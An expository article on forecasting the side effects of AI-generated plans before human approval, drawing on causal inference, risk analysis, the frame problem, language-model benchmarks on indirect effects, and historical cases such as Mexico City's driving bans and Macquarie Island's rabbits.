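# Forecasting the consequences and side effects of AI-generated plans before approval

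## What a forecast of a plan has to contain

AI systems draw up plans for people, such as a change to a company's software, a delivery schedule or a series of laboratory experiments. Someone usually has to decide whether to approve a plan before it is carried out. The written plan covers only part of what would happen if it went ahead, and forecasting its consequences means trying to predict the rest. The methods come from software testing, engineering safety, statistics, economics and military planning, as well as AI research.

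*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty of forecasting a plan's effects. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, produces a database migration, which is a script that changes how a database is organised. The script is valid and does what the user asked, but it also silently removes a foreign-key constraint. This constraint is a rule that the database accepts a record only if the other record it points to exists, and other services depend on it.

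Suppose the database belongs to a shop, and the rule ties every order to an existing customer. Everything works the morning after the migration. A week later, a clerk deletes an old customer account. The database no longer blocks the deletion, so the customer's orders stay behind without an owner, and the billing program crashes because its programmers relied on the rule. The script causes the crash only indirectly, through the clerk's later action and the billing program's dependence on the rule. Logicians call such indirect effects ramifications, and have found even simple ones hard to write down in full.

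The migration has three kinds of effect. The new table layout is the intended effect. The script also locks the database for four minutes, which is a foreseen side effect because the engineer knows about it, accepts it and picks a quiet hour. The lost constraint is an unforeseen side effect. A side effect is any consequence outside the plan's stated goal, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Whether it counts as foreseen depends on who is looking, so a programmer from the billing team might have spotted the missing rule. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk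 from it.

### The world with the plan and the world without it

A forecast of a plan has to describe the difference between what happens with the plan and what happens without it, because some things, such as customers leaving and disks filling up, happen either way. Both futures need equal scrutiny. If the shop refuses the migration, it keeps the old layout and whatever trouble prompted the request. When critics wanted to stop building nuclear reactors because the reactors' risk analysis was incomplete, Kaplan and Garrick replied that any alternative, including doing nothing, would also need a risk analysis, which would be incomplete too.

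Because the difference is one that the plan causes, the forecast has to describe an intervention. In the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), to intervene on a variable is to set its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves all the other causal processes alone. The entry's example is a gas grill, with two equations that matter here:

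Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes, whereas observing it gives information about both. For example, when the gas is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is in place, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. A passer-by who sees a low flame can infer that the gas is low. But if the cook forces the flame to low without turning down the gas, "Flame = low" replaces the equation that determined the flame. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas is still high.

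The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x holds, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone makes x hold. These can differ greatly. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But those with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials, which assign the vitamin by chance, suggest at most a small benefit. The shop could make the same mistake if its log showed that migrations reviewed by the senior engineer cause more outages than the rest. If the senior engineer gets the difficult ones, the log is accurate, but a manager who abolished the reviews because of it would make matters worse.

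According to Madapathi, the two probabilities agree when the forecaster takes into account the action and the full state of the system, and nothing unobserved drives both the action and the outcome. An ordinary predictive model trained on logs can then learn the effects of actions without causal inference methods, provided the logs cover the relevant actions and states.

That condition is hard to meet in approval decisions, because approvers act on things they never write down. Dynomight criticizes futarchy, a scheme for making decisions with betting markets in which bets count only if the decision goes ahead. For example, a board that fires its chief executive may reveal a wider hostility to the company, so bettors can expect a low share price given a firing even if the firing itself would help. The economist Robin Hanson, who devised futarchy, accepts in *Decision Selection Bias* that this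 distortion exists but considers it rare. He argues that it arises only when the decision rests on information that market prices lack. Dynomight answers that letting the market decide doesn't remove the distortion, since each bettor's bet counts only if other, perhaps better informed, people have pushed the price up.

Hanson's condition also applies to plans, whoever is right about markets. An evaluator asked "how will this turn out if we approve it?" may reason that approved plans have usually passed a careful reader, and so give a reassuring answer. That answer is useless to a reader who is waiting for it before deciding whether to approve the plan.

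### Listing outcomes and estimating them

Kaplan and Garrick reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a set of triplets ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩, each containing a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it makes very different risks look alike. Few businesses would be indifferent between a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million and a 1-in-10 chance of losing $10,000, yet both multiply out to $1,000.

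Listing the scenarios and estimating their probabilities and damages are separate tasks, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. A database engineer who is asked whether removing the constraint could leave orders without owners can easily say yes, with near certainty, but nobody asks. Madapathi's own experiments don't test listing, because a fixed rule picks the variable that the safety condition refers to before the planner starts. The planner then simulates each candidate action three steps ahead, discards any whose predicted path breaks the safety condition, and defers if none survive. This is a reasonable way to study estimation, but in a real migration nobody has identified in advance what will break.

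No list of scenarios is ever complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accident risks, complained mainly about the scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick propose adding an "other" category to the table, with its own probability. They concede that this looks like a logical trick, but it lets analysts use evidence to judge how likely the unlisted scenarios are, starting with the fact that none of them has happened yet.

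People are bad at filling in that line, however. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students divided 100 cases of a car failing to start among the branches of a diagram of possible causes. The full diagram had six named branches and "all other problems", to which students gave a share of 0.078. Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. If they had fully accounted for the missing branches, their "other" share would have been 0.468. It only doubled, and they assigned most of the missing failures to the branches still on the page. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned diagram also judged that cars fail to start less often. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly as the students. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found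 that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they too failed to adjust fully.

If the effect carries over to plans, a migration plan will look safer when its proposer lists five risks, each with a sensible probability, than when it lists more, and the approver will not notice that a risk is missing.

### Scoring the forecasts

Three measures describe how well a check performs. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed migrations would do damage, and that an automatic checker flags 15 of them along with 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

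Recall is the share of harmful plans that the check catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless plans that it flags, here 98 out of 980, or 10%. Neither figure means much alone, since a checker that flags everything has perfect recall. Because harmful plans are rare, even a modest false alarm rate leaves the reviewer checking mostly harmless ones. Only 15 of the 113 flagged migrations, about 13%, are harmful.

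Calibration applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of 50 plans a 10% chance of causing an outage, and about five of them do, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. People are mostly not well calibrated. In a study by Slovic and colleagues, when participants gave odds of 100 to 1 that an answer was right, it was right 73% of the time, although those odds correspond to 99%. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers did no better in their own field. They predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way, each giving a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

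Good calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster is useful. A forecaster who assigns a 2% chance of damage to every one of the 1,000 migrations is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the risky ones from the safe ones. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger result in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, for a simple medical setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no patient feature. If a model is well calibrated on past patients and remains so once doctors use it to choose treatments, then using it did not change the outcomes, so it was useless for making those choices.

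A model can rank patients well and still do harm. In one hypothetical example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited. Those patients die sooner, which makes the model's ranking look more accurate than before.

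For the same reason, some forecasts that appear to have failed should not be counted as failures. If a warning leads the engineers to restore the lost constraint, the billing program never crashes, and naive scoring would count the warning as a false alarm. The warning was about the plan as submitted, so a fair score has to compare it with what that version would have done.

### What the record of approvals leaves out

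The arithmetic above depends on knowing which of the 1,000 migrations would do damage. In practice, the shop never runs the 113 flagged migrations. It sees that five of the 887 approved ones break something, but it can't tell that 98 of the rejected ones would have been harmless. It also can't calculate its checker's recall, because its observations are consistent with both extremes. If none of the rejected migrations was harmful, the checker caught none of five and its recall is zero. If all 113 were harmful, it caught 113 of 118, or 96%.

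Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) recalls meeting the same problem as a consultant to a small lender. Repayment records showed who was right when an AI system was stricter than the human loan officers, but not when the AI would have lent and the officers had refused, because no loan had been made.

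D’Amour, explaining a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the size of the blind spot. The records leave the difference in error cost between the officers and the AI uncertain by

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(officers refuse, AI accepts),

where ℓ is the cost of a wrong refusal relative to a wrong acceptance. If the two mistakes cost the same and a tenth of all cases fall in the disputed group, the gap between the two error rates is uncertain by 20 percentage points. Better statistics cannot narrow it without further assumptions or data from another live decision process.

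Forecasting is harder still when proposers adapt to approval decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies cases where decisions also change how applicants behave. It constructs an example in which every accepted case has the same features and the same outcome, so training a model only on accepted cases gives it no information about the others. An AI system trained on which of its plans win approval could similarly make the approved plans more alike, so that their outcomes provide less information about other plans.

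Deciding some approvals at random is the cleanest way to get evidence for these forecasts. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, which does less harm than randomly adopting bad ones and gives sound evidence of what happens without a plan. Learning what the refused plans would have done requires running a few of them, and where they could do real damage, a copy of the system may be the only acceptable place to run them.

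### Who proposes, judges, approves and carries out

Four roles have come up so far: a proposer who writes the plan, an evaluator who forecasts its effects, an approver who decides, and an executor who carries it out. Eric Drexler bases his open agency model on separating these roles, as an alternative to a single opaque agent that plans and acts by itself. Generative models produce many varied plans, most of which are discarded. Diverse and independent critics help compare the rest, and task-bound agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, within budgets and schedules. *Role Architectures*, a follow-up by Drexler, leaves the choice to humans, supported by AI evaluation and explanation, and has the plan reviewed as interim results come in. The aim is to keep the stakes of any one mistake low enough that people can still use systems that usually, but not always, do what they want. Drexler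 allows that one model with different prompts could fill all the roles, but its critiques may then not be independent, because a model that overlooked the constraint when it wrote the migration may well overlook it again as a judge.

The evaluator can use some methods mostly to estimate what a plan would do. A simulator or a dry run on a copied database shows what happens when the plan runs in a stand-in for the real system. Where nobody has built a stand-in, learned world models can predict the next state from the history and a proposed action. Language models can forecast how people and markets would react. Other methods mainly add to the list of what could go wrong. Critics look for flaws in the plan as written, while a red team considers what an opponent would do with it. In a premortem, the planners suppose that the plan has already failed and ask why. Failure mode analysis covers the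 ways each part can break, and systems-theoretic hazard analysis covers harm that arises when every part works as designed.

The approver has to decide whether the predicted harm is bad enough to stop an action, a decision that a predictive guardrail makes automatically. The approver also has to decide how far to mark down the plan with the best forecast, because part of its lead is probably luck. Reversibility estimates cover who could restore the old state if the forecast proved wrong, and what that would take. To judge how much to trust any of these answers, researchers can compare ex ante appraisals, made before anyone acted, with the results of a century of projects and regulations.

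## The frame and ramification problems

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to make a computer reason in formal logic about what actions do. They tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed at first because their description didn't rule out the caller losing the telephone while reading the phone book. They had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

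The frame problem is that a logical description of an action must cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. Two more sentences, known as frame axioms, supply the missing information by stating that moving an object does not affect its colour and that painting it does not affect its position.

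The number of frame axioms grows quickly. With 20 actions and 100 changeable facts, there are 2,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes three facts, 60 pairs are effects and the other 1,940 each need a frame axiom. Each new action adds 97 more.

### One axiom for each fact

The logician Raymond Reiter published a much shorter solution in 1991. For each fact, the author lists every action that can make it true or false, in a single successor-state axiom. Here is one for the shop's rule that every order must belong to an existing customer:

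InForce(result(a, s)) ↔ a = AddRule ∨ (InForce(s) ∧ a ≠ DropRule)

The letter s stands for a situation, a for any action that is possible in it, and result(a, s) for the situation afterwards. Under the axiom, the rule is in force after an action if and only if the action added it, or it was in force before and the action did not drop it. The other 18 actions don't appear in the axiom, so they don't affect whether the rule is in force. A hundred facts now need about a hundred axioms, plus one statement per action of when it is possible.

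This shortcut works only if the axiom lists every cause. Suppose the migration copies the orders into a new table without the rule, then deletes the old table. The axiom doesn't list copying as a cause of losing the rule, so the logic wrongly proves that the rule survives. A missing frame axiom would only have left the question open.

### Why "as little change as possible" fails

Before Reiter's solution, researchers hoped to replace all the frame axioms with one general default assumption that as little as possible changes. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, showed that this default fails even in a story with three actions.

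In their Yale shooting problem, Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting kills Fred if the gun is loaded. Fred should die, but the default allows two histories:

| | At the start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | unloaded, alive | loaded, alive | loaded, alive | loaded, dead |
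| Also allowed | unloaded, alive | loaded, alive | unloaded, alive | unloaded, alive |

In the expected history, two things change. The gun becomes loaded and Fred dies. The rival history also has two changes, because the gun becomes loaded and then unloads itself during the wait, so the shot does nothing. Both histories therefore fit the default equally well, although nothing in the story could have unloaded the gun.

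Counting changes gives the wrong result because an unexplained change counts the same as an explained one. A successor-state axiom for the gun avoids this mistake. The gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so it stays loaded and Fred dies.

### Indirect effects and the suitcase

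Reiter's axioms work well for direct effects. Indirect effects, or ramifications, would make the lists of causes very long, because an axiom for "the billing program is running" would have to list every action by anyone that could eventually crash it. A more natural approach is to write a general constraint on the world and derive the indirect effects from it.

In 1995 the computer scientist Fangzhen Lin used a suitcase to show why a constraint is not enough. The suitcase has two latches and springs open when both are up. At the start the first latch is down, the second is up and the suitcase is closed. Then someone lifts the first latch. The constraint is

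Up(first) ∧ Up(second) → Open

If both latches are up and the suitcase is still closed, the constraint is violated, so either the suitcase could open or the second latch could drop. Each outcome takes one further change, so assuming the least change doesn't determine which happens. The constraint doesn't determine it either, because "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" is logically equivalent to "if the first latch is up and the suitcase is closed, the second latch is down".

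A causal rule, such as "both latches being up causes the suitcase to be open," runs in only one direction. Lin combined such rules with the principle that nothing changes without a cause. With the second latch already up, lifting the first causes the suitcase to open, and the second stays up because no rule provides a cause for it to drop.

*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) computes indirect effects without causal rules by separating stated facts from derived ones. Stated facts persist unless an action removes them, and a reasoning program recomputes whatever follows from them. For the suitcase, a modeller would state the positions of the latches and derive whether the suitcase is open, which gives the right answer. The modeller still has to know which facts depend on which. If the new facts contradict the background rules, the procedure reports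 an inconsistency, which is safer for an approver than silently repairing it with a plausible guess.

The same choice arises in the shop's database, where a bare constraint requires every order to belong to an existing customer. When a clerk tries to delete a customer who has orders, the database could delete the orders too or refuse the deletion. Both keep the constraint true, so the database's designer has to choose.

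If the database deletes the orders too, their loss is a ramification of deleting the customer. If it blocks the deletion, the orders are an obstacle that the clerk may not have known about. This is an example of the qualification problem: nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible, and anyone can think of further requirements. A missed qualification stops a plan from reaching its goal, but a plan that reaches its goal can still do damage through a ramification that was missed.

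### Dennett's robots and the problem of relevance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the frame problem a wider meaning with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon, in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but fails to work out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot finishes proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They design the third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing thousands of things to ignore.

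The technical solutions would help two of these robots. A causal rule that things on a wagon move with it would let the first robot draw the conclusion it missed. Successor-state axioms would let the second work out where the bomb will end up by reasoning back through its planned actions, without proving anything about the walls, but it must first identify the bomb's location as something to check.

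The problem of relevance is deciding which consequences to consider, and the answer depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot taking a teacup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the newly exposed shelf matters more. Most programs in the logical tradition follow what McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating only the facts that there is reason to think have changed. A robot using this strategy would update the cup's location but might not update the location of a spoon resting in it.

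The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant to an action's consequences, and compared the frame problem to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking". One reply is that people overlook consequences too, as novice chess players often do, so a machine only needs a sensible stopping rule. Fodor answered that this doesn't settle where to stop, and the same difficulty arises in plan approval. A reviewer with one hour has to stop somewhere, but a good stopping point depends on the seriousness of effects the reviewer hasn't yet examined.

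Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so flipping the switch changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logicians can describe this change in one line, so it is no obstacle to the technical solutions. But the example shows that how much an action changes depends on which properties someone tracks. A reviewer who describes a database only by its tables and columns will miss the lost constraint and conclude that the migration changed only the layout.

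So the philosophical problem remains, mainly as a problem of knowledge. With the technical solutions, people can write down causal rules they already know and draw conclusions from them. Somebody still has to think of checking billing and find out that the billing program relies on the constraint.

### Language models when the rules are given

The robot in Dennett's story stores its knowledge as a long list of sentences. Language models don't work that way, so how well they find indirect effects has to be tested by experiment.

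*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024), an early test, added indirect effects to puzzles from planning competitions, such as stacking blocks. For example, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. Moving one block can therefore make another stable, although the description of the move doesn't mention that effect. When the models had to write out their answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o got none of the questions with indirect effects right, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 18.4%. Without the indirect effects, GPT-4o had scored 82.5% on questions about effects in the shortest puzzles. Handa and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the standard effects from public copies of the puzzles.

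The test was very small. The published standard errors imply that o1-preview answered seven of 38 questions correctly. Both models did better on true-or-false questions, averaging 57% to 86% depending on the model and the length of the puzzle, though guessing would average 50%. A logic solver generated the correct answers, and it handled indirect effects correctly once someone had written the rules.

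In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) later found labelling errors in the benchmark and corrected those they could identify. They noticed that the models' mistakes matched the classical problems. In a typical ramification error, a model moved a block off another block and onto the table, then recorded the moved block as clear but not the one that had been underneath. To prevent such mistakes, they had the model carry out one action at a time and write down the whole state after each. On questions about effects in a puzzle with vehicles and fuel, this raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 52% to 100%, although two worked examples in the prompt alone raised it to 91%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini often did worse with the method than without it.

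Writing down each state may help because models don't seem to keep track of states by themselves. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside language models as they read about objects being put down, moved and removed. The models gathered the relevant facts all at once at the end, when the question became clear, rather than updating a picture of the world after each event. They handled removals with a crude internal tag that suppressed the object everywhere, which led to predictable errors.

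Newer models still have trouble with long sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels of difficulty, based on how variables behave in a computer program. At the easiest level, a variable never changes once it has a value. At the second it can change, and at the third its new value can depend on old ones. None of the pretrained models tested, including closed frontier models, reliably solved the third level. For plans whose rules are known, though, a model could use an ordinary program to track the changes.

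### Language models when the rules are hidden

A solver can't help with rules that nobody has written down. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict how small simulated worlds would develop, given either explicit rules or only a general description of them. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model predicts changes that don't happen or misses ones that do. With explicit rules, five of the models scored between 0.56 and 0.72. With only the descriptions, all eight scored between 0.03 and 0.15.

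Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models rely on the text of the rules rather than understanding the worlds. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because a prediction counted only if it gave the exact new value, and no forecaster can deduce a number it hasn't been given. The models were better at predicting which rules would take effect, scoring 0.28 to 0.50 without the full rules. Half of the models were "Flash" models, built to be fast and cheap, so the results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

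Company software often contains hidden rules. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment built on ServiceNow, a widely used business platform, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. A hidden workflow lowers the clearance of anyone who holds more than three items. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which takes away equipment the employee is no longer cleared to hold. Each assignment returns a success message, so the agent gets no sign that it has broken the rules.

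Frontier models consistently failed to predict such chains. When Gupta and colleagues showed the agents a log of every database change, task success rose by up to seven times, which suggests that missing information caused many of the failures. Because a log records changes only after they happen, it can help an agent notice damage and adjust its next step, but an approver can't use it to assess the first step beforehand.

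In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to discover the hidden rules by experiment, starting with none. When a record differs from what the agent expected, a language model guesses which earlier action changed it, then tests the guess by trying chosen actions in a fresh environment. If the evidence supports the guess, the system stores a rule that gives the action, the change it causes and when the rule applies. Later agents use these rules when they propose actions and check them against company policy.

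On the *World of Workflows* tasks, the system's rate of safe task completion was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method for improving agents from experience. Learned causal models serve the same purpose, using a predictor fitted to many recorded actions and their results. Gao and colleagues' method needs a fresh environment in which a wrong guess does no harm, which a company can create by copying its database but which can't be created by copying a town or a lake.

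## Unanticipated consequences in social and ecological systems

Most evidence about the side effects of plans for towns and islands comes from plans that people carried out. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* is the classic account of why such plans bring results nobody expected.

Merton calls an action purposive if it involves motives and a choice between alternatives, even if the person acting is unclear about the purpose or chooses unwisely. He counts as consequences only the results that would not have happened without the action. A forecast needs the same comparison, between the future with the plan and the future without it. Unforeseen results can be good or bad. He also warns that people revise their purposes afterwards, as when a thrown rider says he was simply dismounting. Writing the plan down beforehand makes this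 harder, because anyone can compare the result with the stated goal.

### Merton's five sources

Ignorance is the most obvious source of unanticipated consequences. In an experiment published in 1988, the biologists Amos Barkai and Christopher McQuaid moved 1,000 rock lobsters to a South African island that had none. Lobsters normally eat whelks, a kind of sea snail, but the island's whelks were so numerous that they swarmed over the lobsters and ate them. A week later, the biologists could find no live lobsters. Merton adds that some ignorance is reasonable, since finding things out takes time and effort that people need for other things.

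People can make errors when they judge the present situation, predict from it, choose an action or carry it out. A common mistake is to assume that what worked before will work again. For example, myxoma, a virus that kills rabbits, had been a great success on the Australian mainland, so managers tried it on Macquarie Island, an Australian possession halfway to Antarctica. *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact* (Terauds, Doube and colleagues, 2014) reports that a release there in 1966 failed, presumably because no insect on the island could carry the virus from rabbit to rabbit. Managers had to bring in fleas and spend ten years spreading them before the virus took hold.

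Merton's next source is the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the first result so much that they don't consider the later ones. Seal hunters, for example, released the rabbits on Macquarie Island for food in the 1870s. Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel a duty to act regardless of the consequences. Merton's example, from the sociologist Max Weber, is that devout Protestants worked hard and spent little because their faith required it, and the wealth they accumulated then eroded their austerity.

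The last source of unanticipated consequences is a public prediction that changes what it predicts. Predictions can affect human behaviour in this way, but not the path of Halley's comet. In Merton's example, Karl Marx forecast that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. The forecast encouraged workers to organise, and their unions slowed the trend.

These sources need different remedies. An outside evaluator who doesn't share the planner's interests or values may notice consequences that the planner would rather not think about, but is little help when nobody has the knowledge to foresee a consequence, as with the whelks.

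### Unintended, unanticipated and unforeseeable

Later writers mostly replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended". The political scientist Frank de Zwart argues in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015) that this change hides a large and important group of effects that decision-makers expected, did not want and accepted anyway. The four-minute database lock in the shop's migration belongs to this group. An official who calls such a harm "unintended" may be right but still give listeners the false impression that nobody expected it.

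Calling a consequence "unforeseeable" is a stronger claim than calling it "unintended" or "unanticipated". An investigator can show that a consequence was unintended by looking at the goal, and that it was unanticipated by searching the records for a warning and finding none. Showing that it was unforeseeable requires establishing that no reasonable inquiry at the time would have revealed it, which few people who use the word attempt.

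### When people adapt to a rule

Some plans fail because people change their behaviour in response. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic forecasting in 1976. Economists were fitting equations to past data and using them to predict the effects of new policies. In simplified form, such an equation is

y = F(x, θ)

where y is an outcome such as household spending, x is something the government controls, such as taxes, and θ stands for the numbers estimated from past data. Lucas argued that θ depends on the policy in force, because it reflects what people have learned to expect from it. If the policy changes, θ changes too.

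Suppose a government has only ever given one-off tax rebates of $1,000, and households have spent $100 of each and saved the rest. A model fitted to those years predicts $100 of extra spending from any $1,000 tax cut. If the government makes the cut permanent, households can count on the money every year and may spend nearly all of it. The prediction would then be too low by a factor of almost ten, even though the model was accurate about the past. Lucas's critique is that people adapt when policy changes, but it can't be used to predict how much they will adapt to a given plan, and sometimes they hardly adapt at all.

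Researchers have measured the result of Mexico City's driving restriction, Hoy No Circula. Since 1989 it has kept most cars off the road one weekday a week, depending on the last digit of the licence plate. Pacific Standard's *Driving Restrictions Haven’t Cleared Mexico City’s Air* explains that cars with plates ending in five or six are barred on Mondays.

Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, used frequent readings from the city's monitoring stations to look for a drop in pollution when the restrictions began, and found no evidence of one for any pollutant in any version of the analysis. Other data indicated that the restrictions had increased the number of vehicles in circulation and changed their mix.

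Second cars could cancel the ban's benefit even if only a quarter of drivers bought one. Suppose 1,000 drivers each use one car on all five weekdays, for a total of 5,000 car-days a week. The ban removes 1,000 of them. If 250 of the drivers then buy a second car whose plate is banned on a different day, each of these cars can be used on four weekdays. If the driver takes it on the day the first car is banned and a relative uses it on the other three, the second cars add 250 × 4 = 1,000 car-days and bring the total back to 5,000. Because cheap second cars tend to be old and polluting, the air could get worse even if fewer than 250 drivers bought one.

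An early check can make a driving restriction look successful, because people take time to buy the extra cars that let them get around it. Francisco Gallego, Juan-Pablo Montero and Christian Salas found in 2013 that after Mexico City restricted driving, carbon monoxide fell at first, then rose above its old level within about a year.

In 2008 Mexico City extended its driving ban to Saturdays. Planners expected this to cut pollution by around 15%, according to Quartz's *Cities are prohibiting cars to clean up the air*. Lucas Davis examined the effect in *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City* (2017), using data from 29 stations for 2005 to 2012. Henderson reports in *Driving restrictions fail to improve Mexico City air quality* that none of the eight pollutants fell. Davis also found no sign that more people were taking public transport, which suggests that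 drivers were using other cars.

Other cities, including Bogotá, Santiago and São Paulo, adopted similar rules. Resources for the Future's *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City* reports that more than 50 million people lived in cities with such restrictions around the time of Davis's first study.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People also adapt to forecasts. Suppose a traffic office publishes each morning how many cars it expects on a bridge in the next hour. If it forecasts f cars, drivers who dislike queues stay away, and the number that actually come is

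A(f) = 900 − 0.5f

If the office forecasts 900 cars, only 450 come. If it then lowers its forecast to 450, the count rises to 675. Further corrections bring roughly 563 cars, then 619, and the count approaches 600. A forecast of 600 is accurate because it already allows for the drivers' response. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions, so a public prediction can be accurate even when people respond to it.

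Trial and error can fail to find the self-consistent forecast. If drivers react four times as strongly, so that A(f) = 900 − 2f, that forecast is 300. But if an office starts with a forecast of 310 and uses each car count as its next forecast, it gets 280 cars, then 340, then 220, and the error grows each time. *Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalises this to models whose predictions affect the data they are later trained on. It proves that repeated retraining settles down if the population's response to the model is weak enough, relative to properties of the measure of error, and shows that it can fail to settle otherwise.

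They also distinguish a stable model from the best one. A stable model fits the data it helps to create, but another model might produce a smaller error once people have responded to it. Accurate predictions can also accompany bad results, as with the hospital that rationed radiotherapy. The bridge office is exactly right when it predicts 600 cars, but the city might be better off with 400. Merton described the harmful version in 1948 as the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a false rumour that a bank is failing makes depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

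Who will read a forecast therefore matters when assessing a plan. A prediction that a road closure will cause long queues can be right if only the approver sees it but wrong if newspapers print it.

### Feedback, delay and the rabbits of Macquarie Island

The engineer Jay Forrester, who built computer models of companies and cities at MIT, argued in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) that intuition fails in systems with many feedback loops. People learn about cause and effect from experiences like touching a hot stove, where the burn is immediate. In a city, a decision may affect a different district years later, through a series of intermediate changes. Its short-term and long-term effects are often opposite.

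In Forrester's urban model, building cheap housing in a declining city made the decline worse. The housing took up land that employers could have used and attracted more people than the city had jobs for. Critics objected that Forrester had not fitted the model to data from a real city and had left out the suburbs. The general point about feedback doesn't depend on his model, and it can be compared with decades of animal counts from Macquarie Island.

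By the 1970s the island had both cats and rabbits, and cats were killing about 60,000 seabirds a year, according to an estimate from that decade. The Tasmanian parks service began an eradication campaign in 1998 and removed the last cat in 2000. Rabbit numbers then rose steeply, and the rabbits stripped much of the island's vegetation. The figures below come from Terauds and colleagues, who corrected the old counts using thermal cameras, which detect rabbits that observers miss.

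| Period | Cats | Myxoma virus | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | present | not yet established | about 355,000 |
| Late 1980s to mid-1990s | present | released almost every year | 20,000–30,000 |
| 2001 to 2005 | gone | last stocks, running out | rising to about 222,000 |
| 2010 | gone | none left | about 136,000 |
| Assumed in the 1996 cat plan | gone | regular supply | never observed |

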